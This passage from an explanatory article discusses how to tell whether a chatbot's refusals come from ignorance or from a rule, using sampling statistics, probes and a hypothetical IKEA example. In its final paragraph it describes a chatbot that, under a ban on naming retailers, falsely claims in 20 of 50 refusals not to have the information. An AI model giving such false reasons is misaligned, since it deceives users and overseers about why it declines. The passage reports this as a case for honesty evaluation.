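If each reply has a 2% chance of revealing the answer, 20 replies would reveal it only 33% of the time, and it would take about 150 to reach 95%. A model that gives a short run of identical refusals could therefore either not know the answer or not be allowed to give it.

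A probe needs many examples, so the developer would have to train it on other products and their sellers and then test it on Billy. The probe might learn that Scandinavian-sounding names tend to belong to IKEA, and so predict the right seller for a product the model knows nothing about. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the product names would help detect this. A failed probe is weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may store the answer in a form the probe can't read, or retrieve it at a different token from the one probed.

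More than one cause can apply at once. Suppose the model doesn't know who sells an obscure bookcase, and the ban also covers that question. The model still can't give the answer when the ban is lifted, but the ban alone might have been enough to stop it from answering. The test can then confirm that the model lacks the fact, but not what made it decline. UA-Bench avoids a similar problem by leaving out questions that are both faulty and too hard for the model.

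Once the developer knows the cause of the refusals, they can compare it with the reason the model gives. Suppose the chatbot names IKEA in 48 of 50 conversations under the ban on paint manufacturers and in none of 50 under the ban on retailers. The retailer ban is then almost certainly the cause. If the chatbot says in 30 of the 50 refusals that it can't discuss other retailers and in the other 20 that it doesn't have the information, it gives a false reason 40% of the time. Anthropic's rule would allow the 30 honest refusals, as well as refusals with no explanation, but the 20 claims of ignorance would not meet its standard of honesty.
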